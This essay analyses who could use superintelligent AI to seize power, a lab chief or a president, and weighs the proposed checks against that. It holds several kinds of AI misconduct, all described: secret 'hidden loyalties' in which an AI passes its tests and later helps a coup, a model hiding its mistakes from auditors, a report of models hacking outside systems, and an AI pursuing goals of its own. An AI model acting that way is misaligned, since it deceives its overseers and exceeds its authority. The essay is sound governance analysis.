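On a committee of ten executives and ten officials, the President and one friendly chief executive could decide everything that needs only a majority. A chief executive could do something similar on the first committee if his company had six of the ten seats and he had filled the company's other five seats with his subordinates, since he would effectively control a majority of the votes.

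If the committee's decisions had to be unanimous, the President could get past an official's veto by replacing the official, but he couldn't necessarily replace an executive from a merged company. AI 2027 doesn't say who could remove an executive, which may be the most important gap in the committee's rules. The executives' vetoes would give them little power if the President could remove them, but if nobody could, they would hold seats for life on a committee that controls superintelligence.

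Firing people still carries political risk. In October 1973, President Nixon wanted to fire Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused and left. The next in line fired Cox that evening. The public reaction was so fierce that Nixon soon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned the following August. A president who dismissed three committee members in one night would probably get his majority, but the three would know a great deal and have little reason to keep quiet.

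Some officials may also vote against the President's interests without losing their jobs. A few of them may do so when the committee keeps the 2028 election fair.

### Why employees lose their leverage

OpenAI's employees could reverse their board's decision in 2023 because the company was worth little without them and another company was ready to hire them all. As AI improves, a lab will lose less of its value if its employees leave, and other companies will be less ready to hire them all.

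In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AIs speed up algorithmic progress tenfold by June 2027. Even if losing all the human researchers halved that pace, OpenBrain would still progress five times as fast as people working without AI. A mass resignation, which might have finished OpenAI in 2023, would only slow OpenBrain's progress that summer. When the researchers suggest an idea, the AI reports that it tested the idea three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. They work longer and longer hours because they know these are the last months in which their labor will matter.

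Researchers who quit also can't join another American team at the frontier, because the five largest American competitors no longer have AGI projects after the merger. That would be true under either company or state command, since it results from having only one project. The Project would add security rules that make it harder to quit.

Kokotajlo said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans". Aschenbrenner makes a similar point in a footnote about what a rogue chief executive might do, saying the executive would no longer need the staff's cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them.

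Employees can still tell outsiders what is happening inside the lab. One whistleblower who leaks a memo in October 2027 does more to change OpenBrain's leadership than its researchers could have done by walking out. The threat of another leak helps keep the 2028 election fair. But the security measures that stop a spy from copying the model also make it harder to leak a memo. Aschenbrenner complains that the labs of 2024 had so few internal controls that an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed. Stricter controls would fix that, but would probably also catch some whistleblowers.

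A whistleblower also has to understand what is happening. By April 2028, the AIs are explaining the latest research to OpenBrain's technical staff, maddeningly slowly, and the staff keep falling further behind. If something were wrong with Safer-4, they probably wouldn't know, even though they might be the last people able to warn the public.

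## Which branch makes it easier for a few people to seize power?

A coup normally needs many people to drive the tanks, occupy the television station and arrest the ministers, and any of them can refuse, hesitate or warn the other side. Whoever controlled an AI that did these jobs on command would not need their cooperation. That would probably be the chief executive if the company kept control of the lab, and a president or a few of his officials if the government took it over.

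### Aschenbrenner's case against the chief executive

Aschenbrenner thinks the chief executive is the greater danger. In Situational Awareness, he calls it quite plausible that the head of a private lab with superintelligence could overthrow the US government, even without employees' help. He compares private control of superintelligence to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal, or letting a nonprofit board decide to take over the arsenal.

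Aschenbrenner's alternative is the chain of command that already controls the armed forces. He calls the argument Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the 18th-century politician who trusted long-lived institutions more than clever new designs. The US military could already kill nearly every civilian in the country or take power. Laws, courts, elections and a shared loyalty to the constitution have restrained it for over two centuries, without private companies needing nuclear weapons of their own to keep it in check. He considers it a great achievement of civilization that governments have the biggest guns, because people can then settle disputes in court. To him, the radical proposal is to let chief executives hold military power and hope they turn out to be benevolent dictators.

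Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that corporate governance was not designed to control political power and has not been tested in that role. A chief executive with AGI might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the normal rules held, power would end up with the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society.

### When soldiers can refuse

The governments in the record Aschenbrenner relies on all needed people to carry out their orders. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. He didn't do it, many of his soldiers moved slowly, and within three hours 190 lawmakers had voted unanimously to end martial law.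 The constitution gave them the right to hold that vote, but they had time to do so because the soldiers were reluctant, whereas obedient robots could have cleared the chamber in minutes.

In other countries, the law has often failed to prevent coups. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 coup attempts worldwide since 1950, and about half succeeded. Rules against coups work best when officers expect one another to follow them, because an officer who doubts that his colleagues will join a coup has a good reason not to take part. A leader with an AI army doesn't have to worry about what officers expect, so Aschenbrenner's point that a rogue executive wouldn't need his staff applies equally to a president who no longer needs human soldiers.

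Nuclear weapons are a poor comparison here too, because they are nearly useless for a coup. Nobody can govern a country by threatening to bomb its cities. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the security consultancy Gladstone AI, argues that most of the power of nuclear weapons comes from what they can destroy, while somebody who controlled a superintelligence might be able to reshape the world directly. The report concludes that the usual American checks and balances would fail in both a private lab and a national project. An official with a four-year appointment might end up with more power than any leader in history, though nobody had picked him for that. Rulers might also stop depending on the public for money. If Xi Jinping could tax an automated economy, he would no longer need Chinese workers or have a financial reason to keep them alive.

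Aschenbrenner could answer that robots won't replace soldiers quickly. The US armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, and replacing them would take factories, time and money from Congress. Until then, a president with superintelligence would need human help for most things that involve force. However, surveillance, hacking and propaganda don't require robots, and if a president used them well, fewer people might refuse to help.

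Military AI doesn't have to obey every order. Developers could train it to refuse illegal ones, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened 19-year-old soldier. But existing institutions wouldn't provide this check automatically. Someone would have to train the AI to refuse, and if the state absorbed the lab, that person would probably work for the President.

### Three ways to do without followers

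*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a very small group could seize power, even in an established democracy, and identifies three new dangers.

One way to seize power is to replace soldiers, police and civil servants with AI systems that obey only one person. A president can do this openly by arguing that the commander-in-chief's robots should obey the commander-in-chief. That sounds like ordinary military discipline, and many people would agree. A chief executive can make his company's AI workforce loyal to himself with even less controversy, but that workforce can't arrest senators. He would also have to build his own armed force, which is hard to do unnoticed, or gain influence over the government's.

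The second is hidden loyalty, in which an AI seems to serve everyone but secretly favors one person or a small group. A mild version might give thousands of officials advice that leans slightly toward its maker's interests. In a severe version, military robots pass all their tests, enter service and later take part in a coup. If AI systems build their own successors, an early model's loyalty might pass to later ones. A company head is best placed to create a hidden loyalty, because his staff train the models that everyone else uses. A president whose government only buys AI would need accomplices inside a lab.

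The third is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities, such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. The lab's leaders have this by default, because they can use a new model internally before releasing it. A president depends on what the lab shows him unless he commands it. If he does, he can keep its best model from Congress, the courts and his opponents, and secrecy law gives him a publicly acceptable reason.

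| Danger | Head of a private lab | President who only buys AI | President who commands the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI workforce loyal to one person | Easy inside the company, which has no army | Possible if suppliers build what he asks for | Possible throughout the government, without having to persuade a supplier |
| Hidden loyalty | Easiest, since the company trains the models | Needs accomplices inside a lab | Has authority over the people who train the models |
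| Exclusive access | Has it until release | Depends on what the lab shares | Has it, and can use secrecy law to keep it |

A government takeover would add the best AI to the army a president already controls, whereas a chief executive starts with the AI but no army. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that, of the possible developers of AGI, a private company is the least likely to become a de facto world government, because its own government has far more force, can monitor it and can step in. Nobody within the country can do that to a government's own project, though foreign countries might still threaten war or cut off the supply of chipmaking equipment.

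Forethought nevertheless says that taking the world government scenario seriously makes a government-led project more desirable. The two positions are compatible, because a company is less likely to get that far, but if it did, the public would have almost no claim on it, whereas a democratic government at least starts out with some duty to its citizens. Forethought also expects the government to intervene eventually if a private lab gets there first, and fears that the resulting government project would be rushed.

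As long as people still do most of the state's work, a president who controls the leading lab seems closer to unchecked power than a chief executive who runs it, because the president already commands the army and the executive would have to overcome it. This reverses if the lab reaches superintelligence before officials understand what it has, which is the situation Aschenbrenner has in mind. The executive could then seize power before anyone intervened, so the threat of intervention would not deter them.

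A commenter discussing *AI-Enabled Coups* raises another danger that applies to both men. Anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and couldn't easily have people check it. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotter would already have done much of the work of putting it in power.

### One project or several

Hadshar and Davidson also wrote Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024), which is about how many projects there should be, regardless of who commands them. Most of their worries about a single project would apply to Bostrom's AGI Corp, a private company that has bought its rivals. These worries would also partly apply to several labs that all took orders from one president.

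It is unclear how merging the West's AI labs into one project would affect racing. A bigger lead over China would give the United States more time to pause later, so pooling all the West's chips to go faster now could mean less racing at the most dangerous stage. But a merged project might lose that advantage to bureaucracy and weaker innovation, or to Chinese countermeasures such as a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Separate labs have an incentive to cut corners on safety, but also to look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

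Hadshar and Davidson argue that a single project's better security would keep many weaker groups from stealing its AI, but that China has the resources to respond by trying harder. Centralization is therefore more likely to stop dangerous AI from spreading widely than to stop China from getting it.

They are more confident that one project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any separate lab, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing or find a hidden loyalty. It would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would fall further behind. The project and the government would also be less able to check each other. However, they say competition could make hidden loyalties easier in one way, because a chief executive in a tight race has a good excuse for skipping the checks.

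Careful design could reduce the danger. The project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could bar it from buying advertisements, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. Such a law would have stopped Tegmark's Omega Team. But Hadshar and Davidson consider these protections weaker than real competition, because a government can drop a policy, while profits keep rival labs in business.

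Their best guess is that centralization would be bad overall because it would concentrate power, but they stress that they are unsure and warn readers against being very confident that it would be good. Their conclusion also depends on how likely an AI takeover is. They put the danger from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and accept that a higher figure could change their conclusion.

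### Would more labs mean more chances of disaster?

Several readers pressed them on that number. One compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are aligned AIs and some are misaligned. More projects means more draws. If each project had a 10% chance of building a catastrophically misaligned AI, and the chances were independent, the risk would be:

- with one project, 10%
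- with four projects, 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%

The real increase would probably be smaller, because labs use similar methods and would tend to succeed or fail together. The commenter also doubted that an aligned AI with a three-month head start could do much to protect everyone from a misaligned one, and advised making as few attempts to build advanced AI as possible.

This is the best reply to Hadshar and Davidson, and the same reasoning applies to people. Four labs have four chief executives, any of whom might want absolute power. But an ambitious executive with three strong rivals has to worry that they will notice and stop him, using AI nearly as good as his. That protection disappears if one lab gets far ahead. The authors would therefore consider requiring the leader to sell its rivals somewhat weaker models, trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one.

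Another reader thought merging the labs would slow AI down a lot, citing nuclear fusion. Many fusion projects were learning quickly in the 1960s, but progress became very slow after the money went to a few large reactors of one type. Someone replied that fusion had probably stalled because it lacked good enough materials, which only became available recently. If bureaucracy did slow a merged lab, it would at least leave more time for safety work. One author agreed that this was reasonable but didn't want a delay that made everyone less competent.

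Hadshar and Davidson hope that regulation can keep several labs from racing recklessly. A commenter doubted that this would go well, and said that if it did, the result should probably count as centralization anyway. That stretches the word, since the labs would still be separate, but the commenter found a weak point in the case for having several. A regulator strong enough to stop them all from racing might also be strong enough to tell them all whom their AIs should obey. Having several labs would then protect nobody from the person who controlled the regulator.

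### Safeguards and who could remove them

Many soldiers and staff can now notice a plot and refuse to help with it. Most proposals try to restore some of that protection.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Who could remove it in a company | Who could remove it in a state project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared logs of AI use | An insider secretly using the AI against the others | The chief executive, unless a law requires them | Whoever decides which officials may see secrets |
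| Rules on whom the AI obeys | A workforce that carries out one person's illegal orders | Whoever can have the model retrained | Whoever commands the people who train it |
| Legislative oversight | Long abuses that nobody outside knows about | Congress, though a company may hide a lot if the law is weak | Congress, or a president who withholds information |
| Several competing projects | Exclusive access, and hidden loyalties that no outsider can find | A company that buys its rivals or leaves them far behind | A president and Congress who merge them |
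| An allied project | One country's leader commanding the AI alone | The contractor can't, but it might deceive the inspectors | The United States, by walking out |

In AI 2027, the whole committee can read the logs, which protects its members from each other but does little to protect anyone outside. If twenty people on the committee agreed to keep power for themselves, being able to read each other's plans would not stop them. Seizing power would be harder if outsiders, such as a court or a congressional committee, could also read the logs.

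Rules on whom the AI obeys could do more. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects to set and enforce rules against misuse, and to have experts check their systems for hidden loyalties. Automation replaces people who could refuse to help with a coup, but an AI trained to refuse would restore that check, and every copy would refuse. It is hard to settle who should decide what is legal, since a president's lawyers can usually find an argument for what he wants, and a court may take weeks to reject it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 also shows that armed forces dislike a supplier that can refuse its requests. An AI that sometimes refuses its commander would bother them more, and they could fairly ask who had written its rules for refusing. If a chief executive wrote those rules to guard against misuse by the president, the executive would gain some influence over the army.

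It would be safer if no single person could order the retraining. Nuclear command is a poor model for decisions at the top, because the President has sole authority to order a strike, but *America's Superintelligence Project* finds useful ideas at lower levels of command. Base commanders can sometimes launch without waiting for the President, subject to additional checks, because a response has to be fast. An AI project could likewise let operators make a few narrowly defined decisions quickly and require several independent approvals for major ones. It could also forbid anyone from consulting a highly persuasive AI alone. Checking requests to an AI is harder than checking launch orders, because a launch officer has very few choices and a user can type anything.

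The same report recommends that overseers talk to researchers directly and constantly. Dozens of people in government and at the labs said that labs' policy teams filter what the government learns. Some officials knew they weren't getting the full picture, and many researchers wanted to tell them more but weren't allowed to. One former OpenAI researcher said that the board's function was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. The report proposes legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems. A chief executive could not cancel this protection as they could a company policy, because only Congress can repeal a law. But a president who controls prosecutors and security clearances could still frighten people out of using it.

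Gladstone acknowledges that these checks take time and that a decision is more likely to leak when more people know about it. It still wants the checks in place well before anyone needs them, because a group that already controls superintelligence has little reason to accept new ones.

Congress can demand testimony, cut off money and make some abuses a crime, but its members would be questioning people with much better AI than their own. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing the strongest systems among several groups, which could include Congress and the courts. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If four companies built the army's robots, a hidden loyalty built into one company's robots would affect about a quarter of the total. That might still be enough to start a coup, but the other robots could oppose it.

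### Could allies prevent a seizure?

The remaining idea is to give foreign governments some of the control. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield compares private, national and US-led allied projects by their risk of misuse, which he defines as an AI's owner violating other people's rights, for example by eroding democracy. He ranks the national project as the most dangerous, the private one second and the allied one safest, since several governments would have to take part in a decision. He also thinks the allied project would be the hardest to set up. These rankings are his judgment, and he gives little reason for rating companies safer than a national project, even though he also says that companies lack adequate protections against misuse.

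Belfield also discusses a technical way to share control. Future AI chips could require every party to approve a large training run with a cryptographic key before it begins, which would give each party a veto. A president or chief executive then couldn't secretly train a successor model on those chips. Engineers would first have to build the feature into new chips, and it wouldn't stop anyone from misusing an existing model.

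Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* contains a much more detailed design, based on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. There would be nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban large training runs elsewhere on their territory unless the project approved them. Votes would depend on shares:

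- The United States would hold 52%, enough to win any ordinary vote alone.
- The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, so all nine together would have 67%, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision.
- All the other members and shareholders would hold the remaining 33%.

Major decisions would include choosing the company, deploying a model and setting limits on whom the AI may serve. Forethought suggests that one limit should forbid loyalty to any single person or country. According to the plan's summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to win over at least five of the other eight. An American president could run the project from day to day but couldn't legally make its AI serve only him.

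The draft treaty at the end of the same document leaves out the founders' separate vote, which could let the United States make major decisions alone, including dropping the rule on loyalty. Companies may buy shares but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% set aside for later investors, and only voting shares counted, the American share of the vote would rise to 52/77, or about 67.5%.

Forethought prefers fixed voting shares to one vote per person because AGI could make populations grow very fast, and a country that created billions of digital citizens could outvote everyone else. Forethought also thinks that a coalition of democracies gets most of the benefit of a world democracy. Moving from one ruler to a system that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while extending that system to all eight billion multiplies the number by only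 80. This is a reasonable way to compare the range of values that would influence the future, but it doesn't address the objection that billions of people never agreed to be ruled by the coalition.

The plan relies on more than votes. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, every founder would have access to switches that could disable the data centers, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. Forethought concedes that Washington might refuse the switches and offers a weaker version in which each country can destroy only its own chips. The company training the model could still plant a hidden loyalty in it, so the members would need inspectors who understood the company's work.

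The author only tentatively supports the plan and has become more hesitant since first writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment. The author also worries that the project could concentrate more power than well-regulated companies would. The arrangement would therefore be temporary, and a new one would be due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

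A president who wanted sole control before then could leave the project and seize the data centers in the United States. If the split weights worked as planned, he would have half the chips but no usable copy of the model. He might still be able to get one, because the parts have to be combined whenever the model runs, and half of the machines it runs on would be in his country.

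## How have the forecasts of government takeover held up?

In early December 2026, the leaders of the big American AI companies still had the final say over what their labs trained. Most of the dates in the takeover forecasts fall in 2027 and 2028, so this doesn't refute them. The table lists the main dated claims in *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* about government involvement.

| Due | Forecast | Source | Status in early December 2026 |
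|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China starts merging its AI research into one state-backed effort | AI 2027 | Missed, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon buys much more from the leading lab | AI 2027 | Partly met |
| 2026 or 2027 | Washington's mood turns somber, and officials ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI | Situational Awareness | Partly met |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | The Project is under way, and its core researchers move to a secure site | Situational Awareness | Not yet due, and no sign of it |
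| February 2027 | The President considers nationalization but only tightens the lab's contract | AI 2027 | Not yet due |
| May 2027 | Everyone who works on the lab's models needs a security clearance | AI 2027 | Not yet due |
| August 2027 | The White House plans to take rivals' data centers if America's lead shrinks | AI 2027 | Not yet due |
| October 2027 | A joint Oversight Committee governs the lab | AI 2027 | Not yet due |
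| November 2027 | The government merges the leading labs (slowdown ending only) | AI 2027 | Not yet due |

The forecasts were most clearly wrong about China. In AI 2027, the Chinese government sends over 80% of its new AI chips to a single site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and the country's best researchers gradually join one collective. In reality, Chinese developers still compete with each other, and the government steers them but has not merged them.

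The forecast about Pentagon contracts is harder to grade, partly because AI 2027 has the Pentagon expand them "quietly". The Pentagon has become a customer of the frontier labs. According to the AI Now Institute, the Pentagon's contracts include "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which companies predict what their next models might make possible. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, said it was dubious that labs are good at this. Neither forecast includes the Pentagon cutting off one of the best labs, as it did with Anthropic in February 2026.

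Forecasts covering only a few months have also gone wrong. BISI's March 2026 analysis, *OpenAI-DoW Deal*, called it highly likely that Anthropic would sue and that the case would test the government's power under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic did sue, but the Pentagon never used the Act.

AI 2027's dates are also approximate. Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also considered it plausible that the events of 2027 would unfold up to five times more slowly. The Oversight Committee appears nine months into that year, so at a fifth of the speed it would appear after 45 months, in October 2030. If no committee exists by the end of 2027, that will be only weak evidence against the scenario. Aschenbrenner's forecast has a firmer deadline, because he expects The Project to be under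 way before 2029.

### Has the mood turned somber?

Aschenbrenner expected people in Washington to be scared by about now, and some are. Senior officials spent much of 2026 in urgent meetings after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could hack.

The President has been much more cheerful about AI. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on September 29 he launched an AI-powered website for federal services and promised not to "stifle" a technology that he said would eclipse the Industrial Revolution. He also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. On December 3 the White House repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries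 in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The forecast is about half right. Many of the President's advisers are worried, but the President himself would have to order a takeover.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in its 2024 report, earlier than Aschenbrenner predicted. As Hastings-Woodhouse recounts, it urged a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission mainly wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI and cloud companies and to give their supplies top priority under defense rules. That differs greatly from the original Manhattan Project, whose laboratories the government owned. The commission can only advise Congress, which had not set up the program two years later.

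Two years without a takeover may be weak evidence against the forecasts. Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb at first produced only a committee, and Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his research. If the commission's November 2024 report is comparable to the letter, the same 28-month delay before major government action would end in March 2027. But the administration considered AI policy repeatedly in 2026 and chose other measures, so slowness alone doesn't explain the lack of a takeover.

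### Shares for the government

On June 5, 2026, President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI would donate its shares to a "Public Wealth Fund" that the company had proposed in April. Anthropic was not in talks about giving up equity.

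*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM but had no legal mechanism for doing the same with AI companies. In July it became public that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) adds that Altman wanted the other leading companies to give the same percentage. By early December no company had announced a deal.

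A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $70 billion at the valuation of about $1.4 trillion that the company was reportedly seeking in late September. It would give the government very little control, however, since it is smaller than the minority stakes that Cheng and Katzke had in mind and OpenAI's foundation would still appoint the directors.

The stake might even make officials more reluctant to use the powers they already have. If they delayed a dangerous model and OpenAI's value fell by a tenth, the public fund would lose $7 billion on paper. Critics quoted by Tech Times object more generally that the government would profit from companies it regulates. Supporters think ownership would give the government leverage over how companies use their most powerful systems, which is more plausible with the 50% stake that Senator Sanders wants.

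### The White House Accord

The administration responded to the year's safety failures mainly with a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

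The accord had no dates at first. After a meeting on December 3, the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

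The accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who doesn't start until spring. If the auditor then found that the newest model had been hiding its mistakes, and officials wanted training to stop, the chief executive could still continue it under the accord.

The task force's membership fits Aschenbrenner's forecast better than the accord does. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and a vice chair is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who called Anthropic an unacceptable threat during the Pentagon's dispute with the company. Security officials now have a regular way to meet the labs' representatives and set dates with them. In AI 2027, a modest contract grows into a committee that governs the lab. The accord could grow too, since it mentions future "laws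 or regulations". So far, though, the officials have used the task force to set dates for the companies' self-supervision.

The next table places each step on the range from regulation to nationalization, along with the order and the export controls of June.

| Step | Place on the range | Did it move final command? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's recommendation, November 2024 | Defense contracts, had Congress acted on it | No |
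| Order on early access, June 2, 2026 | Below regulation, since companies may decline | No |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models, June 12–30 | Regulation, with an effective veto over release | No, though officials decided who could use the models |
| Talk of donated shares, since June | Small government shareholding | No, and a deal for 5% wouldn't either |
| White House Accord, September 29 | Below regulation | No |
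| Deadlines for teams and auditors, December 3 | Below regulation | No |

Voluntary steps can still change what companies do. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to consider leaving up to 30 days in their release schedules for government access. The law firm also sees some continuity between the order and the voluntary safety commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023. Aschenbrenner expected the labs to merge "voluntarily", but in 2026 Washington was still using voluntary commitments for testing and audits.

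### What RAND's exercises found

No government has yet faced an AI company with a credible claim to superintelligence, so researchers have used role-playing exercises to explore what officials might do. AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. The largest published series is Infinite Potential, from the research organization RAND. Participants act as the President's national security team on the day after a crisis, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Staff present possible responses, and the group recommends one to the President.

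RAND's Rich Girven reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so about 13 people took part on average. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

The exercise closest to Aschenbrenner's forecast is Two Moonshots, which had been run six times when *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) described it. The players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold that it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support. The players now face a rival close behind and a private lab that wants help, two of the conditions under which The Project might begin.

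The players often recommended investment and looser energy rules. They also identified ways to give labs access to sensitive or even classified data, and wanted a framework for dealing with the companies as the technology became more powerful. These measures would strengthen the companies and leave them in charge. Predd and colleagues do not highlight merging the labs or taking one over among their findings, and they do not report how many players favored either step.

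The players disagreed more about China. Those who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing. Many also wanted the government to be able to check for itself whether the company had AGI. Checking makes sense before buying or seizing a lab, but a fast intelligence explosion might not leave enough time for it.

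*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another scenario in the series, Robot Insurgency. Participants stressed that before a crisis, the government should have a detailed plan, more resilient infrastructure and the ability to analyze AI and cyberattacks quickly. With all three, the government would have less reason to seize a lab in a panic, but it would also be better able to run one.

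### What exercises can show about likelihood

Girven says the purpose of the series is "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises are good evidence of which options occur to experienced people and what information those people lack, but much weaker evidence of how often a real government would choose a takeover.

One reason is the small number of runs. Suppose that all six groups in Two Moonshots had rejected a takeover, and that each had decided independently. Even if a typical group had a 39% chance of choosing one, six in a row would reject it about one time in twenty:

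0.61^6 ≈ 0.05

Six rejections would therefore still be compatible with quite a high chance of a takeover.

The design of Two Moonshots also makes cooperation the obvious response, because the company asks for help. Players might have reacted differently if it had refused to share its model, or if they had learned about the breakthrough from a spy. They also don't have to win elections or defend their orders in court, and the game lasts only two hours. RAND could learn more about takeovers by running the same crisis with a cooperative company for half the groups and a defiant one for the rest.

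### Centralization in RAND's eight scenarios

A separate 2025 report from RAND sets out eight scenarios for how AGI might change the long-run balance of power between countries, depending on whether its development is centralized or decentralized. geopolitic.ro (2025) summarizes three of them. In "The New '90s", centralized development gives the United States a lead over everyone else. In "Cold War 2", decentralized development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", there are several developers at first, but a large AI malfunction leads the world to stop them all.

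This axis is useful for judging Aschenbrenner's argument that the West should combine its efforts, but it doesn't show who is in command. A reader who took "centralized" to mean "nationalized" would count more government takeovers than such scenarios contain.

The scenarios also have no probabilities attached. They were chosen to cover different possibilities, so an outcome that appeared in two of the eight would not necessarily be 25% likely.

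### The odds of nationalization

The prediction markets on this subject are small. In 2025 or earlier, traders using play money put the chance that a top US AI lab would be nationalized by 2030 at 42%. A similar question, on whether the United States or Britain would nationalize any frontier lab by 2035, stood at 45%. The second probability is only three points higher, even though the question allows five more years and another country. Taken literally, the two prices mean that if no top American lab had been nationalized by 2030, the chance of either country nationalizing a frontier lab by 2035 would be 3/58, or about 5%. There is no obvious reason for the risk to mostly disappear in 2030, so the prices are probably rough.

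The definition of nationalization matters even more. One market on when the first lab will be nationalized counts a new government project that becomes the country's leading lab, but excludes a relationship that merely resembles the one between the government and its military contractors. Aschenbrenner expects a relationship much like that, so The Project could begin when he predicts, with officials in full command, and this market might still not count it as nationalization.

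On a third play-money question, traders gave a 31% chance that OpenAI would be nationalized or have the Defense Production Act applied to it by mid-2030. A single priority order under the Act could satisfy the second condition. President Biden's 2023 reporting rule relied on the Act, so on a loose reading the government had already applied it to OpenAI.

Two other markets concern shares:

- Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta* also covers xAI and asks about ownership by 2026. It stood at 10% in December 2025.
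- Orrery's *Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI?* tracks a real-money market on Polymarket that closes at the end of 2026. It stood at 13% in May, before Trump's remarks about shares.

Neither price deserves much weight. Only about $3,000 was available to trade in the Polymarket contract, and Orrery warns that small orders could move its price. With a few weeks left, both questions seem likely to end in "no", as the traders expected.

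The next table shows how four possible events would count under the different definitions.

| Event | Nationalization, with contractors excluded | Government owns 5% | Act applied to OpenAI | State gains final command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI donates 5% of its shares | No | Yes | No | No |
| The Pentagon uses a priority order to go first in OpenAI's queue | No | No | Yes | No |
| Labs merge under defense contracts, and officials decide what to train | Probably no | No | Only if officials use it | Yes |
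| A new government lab overtakes the companies | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The first two events would produce headlines about government control without changing who decides what to train. The third would transfer command but might not move the nationalization market, so a forecaster could think it likely and give nationalization low odds without contradiction.

Five of AI 2040's authors gave Plan B a chance of 8–15%, much lower than the 42% from the play-money market, but Plan B requires sabotage of China's projects as well as a merger, and it doesn't require the government to own anything. The 42% looks high for outright ownership because the government would have to compensate the owners, and OpenAI is now seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion while Anthropic hopes for more than $2 trillion.
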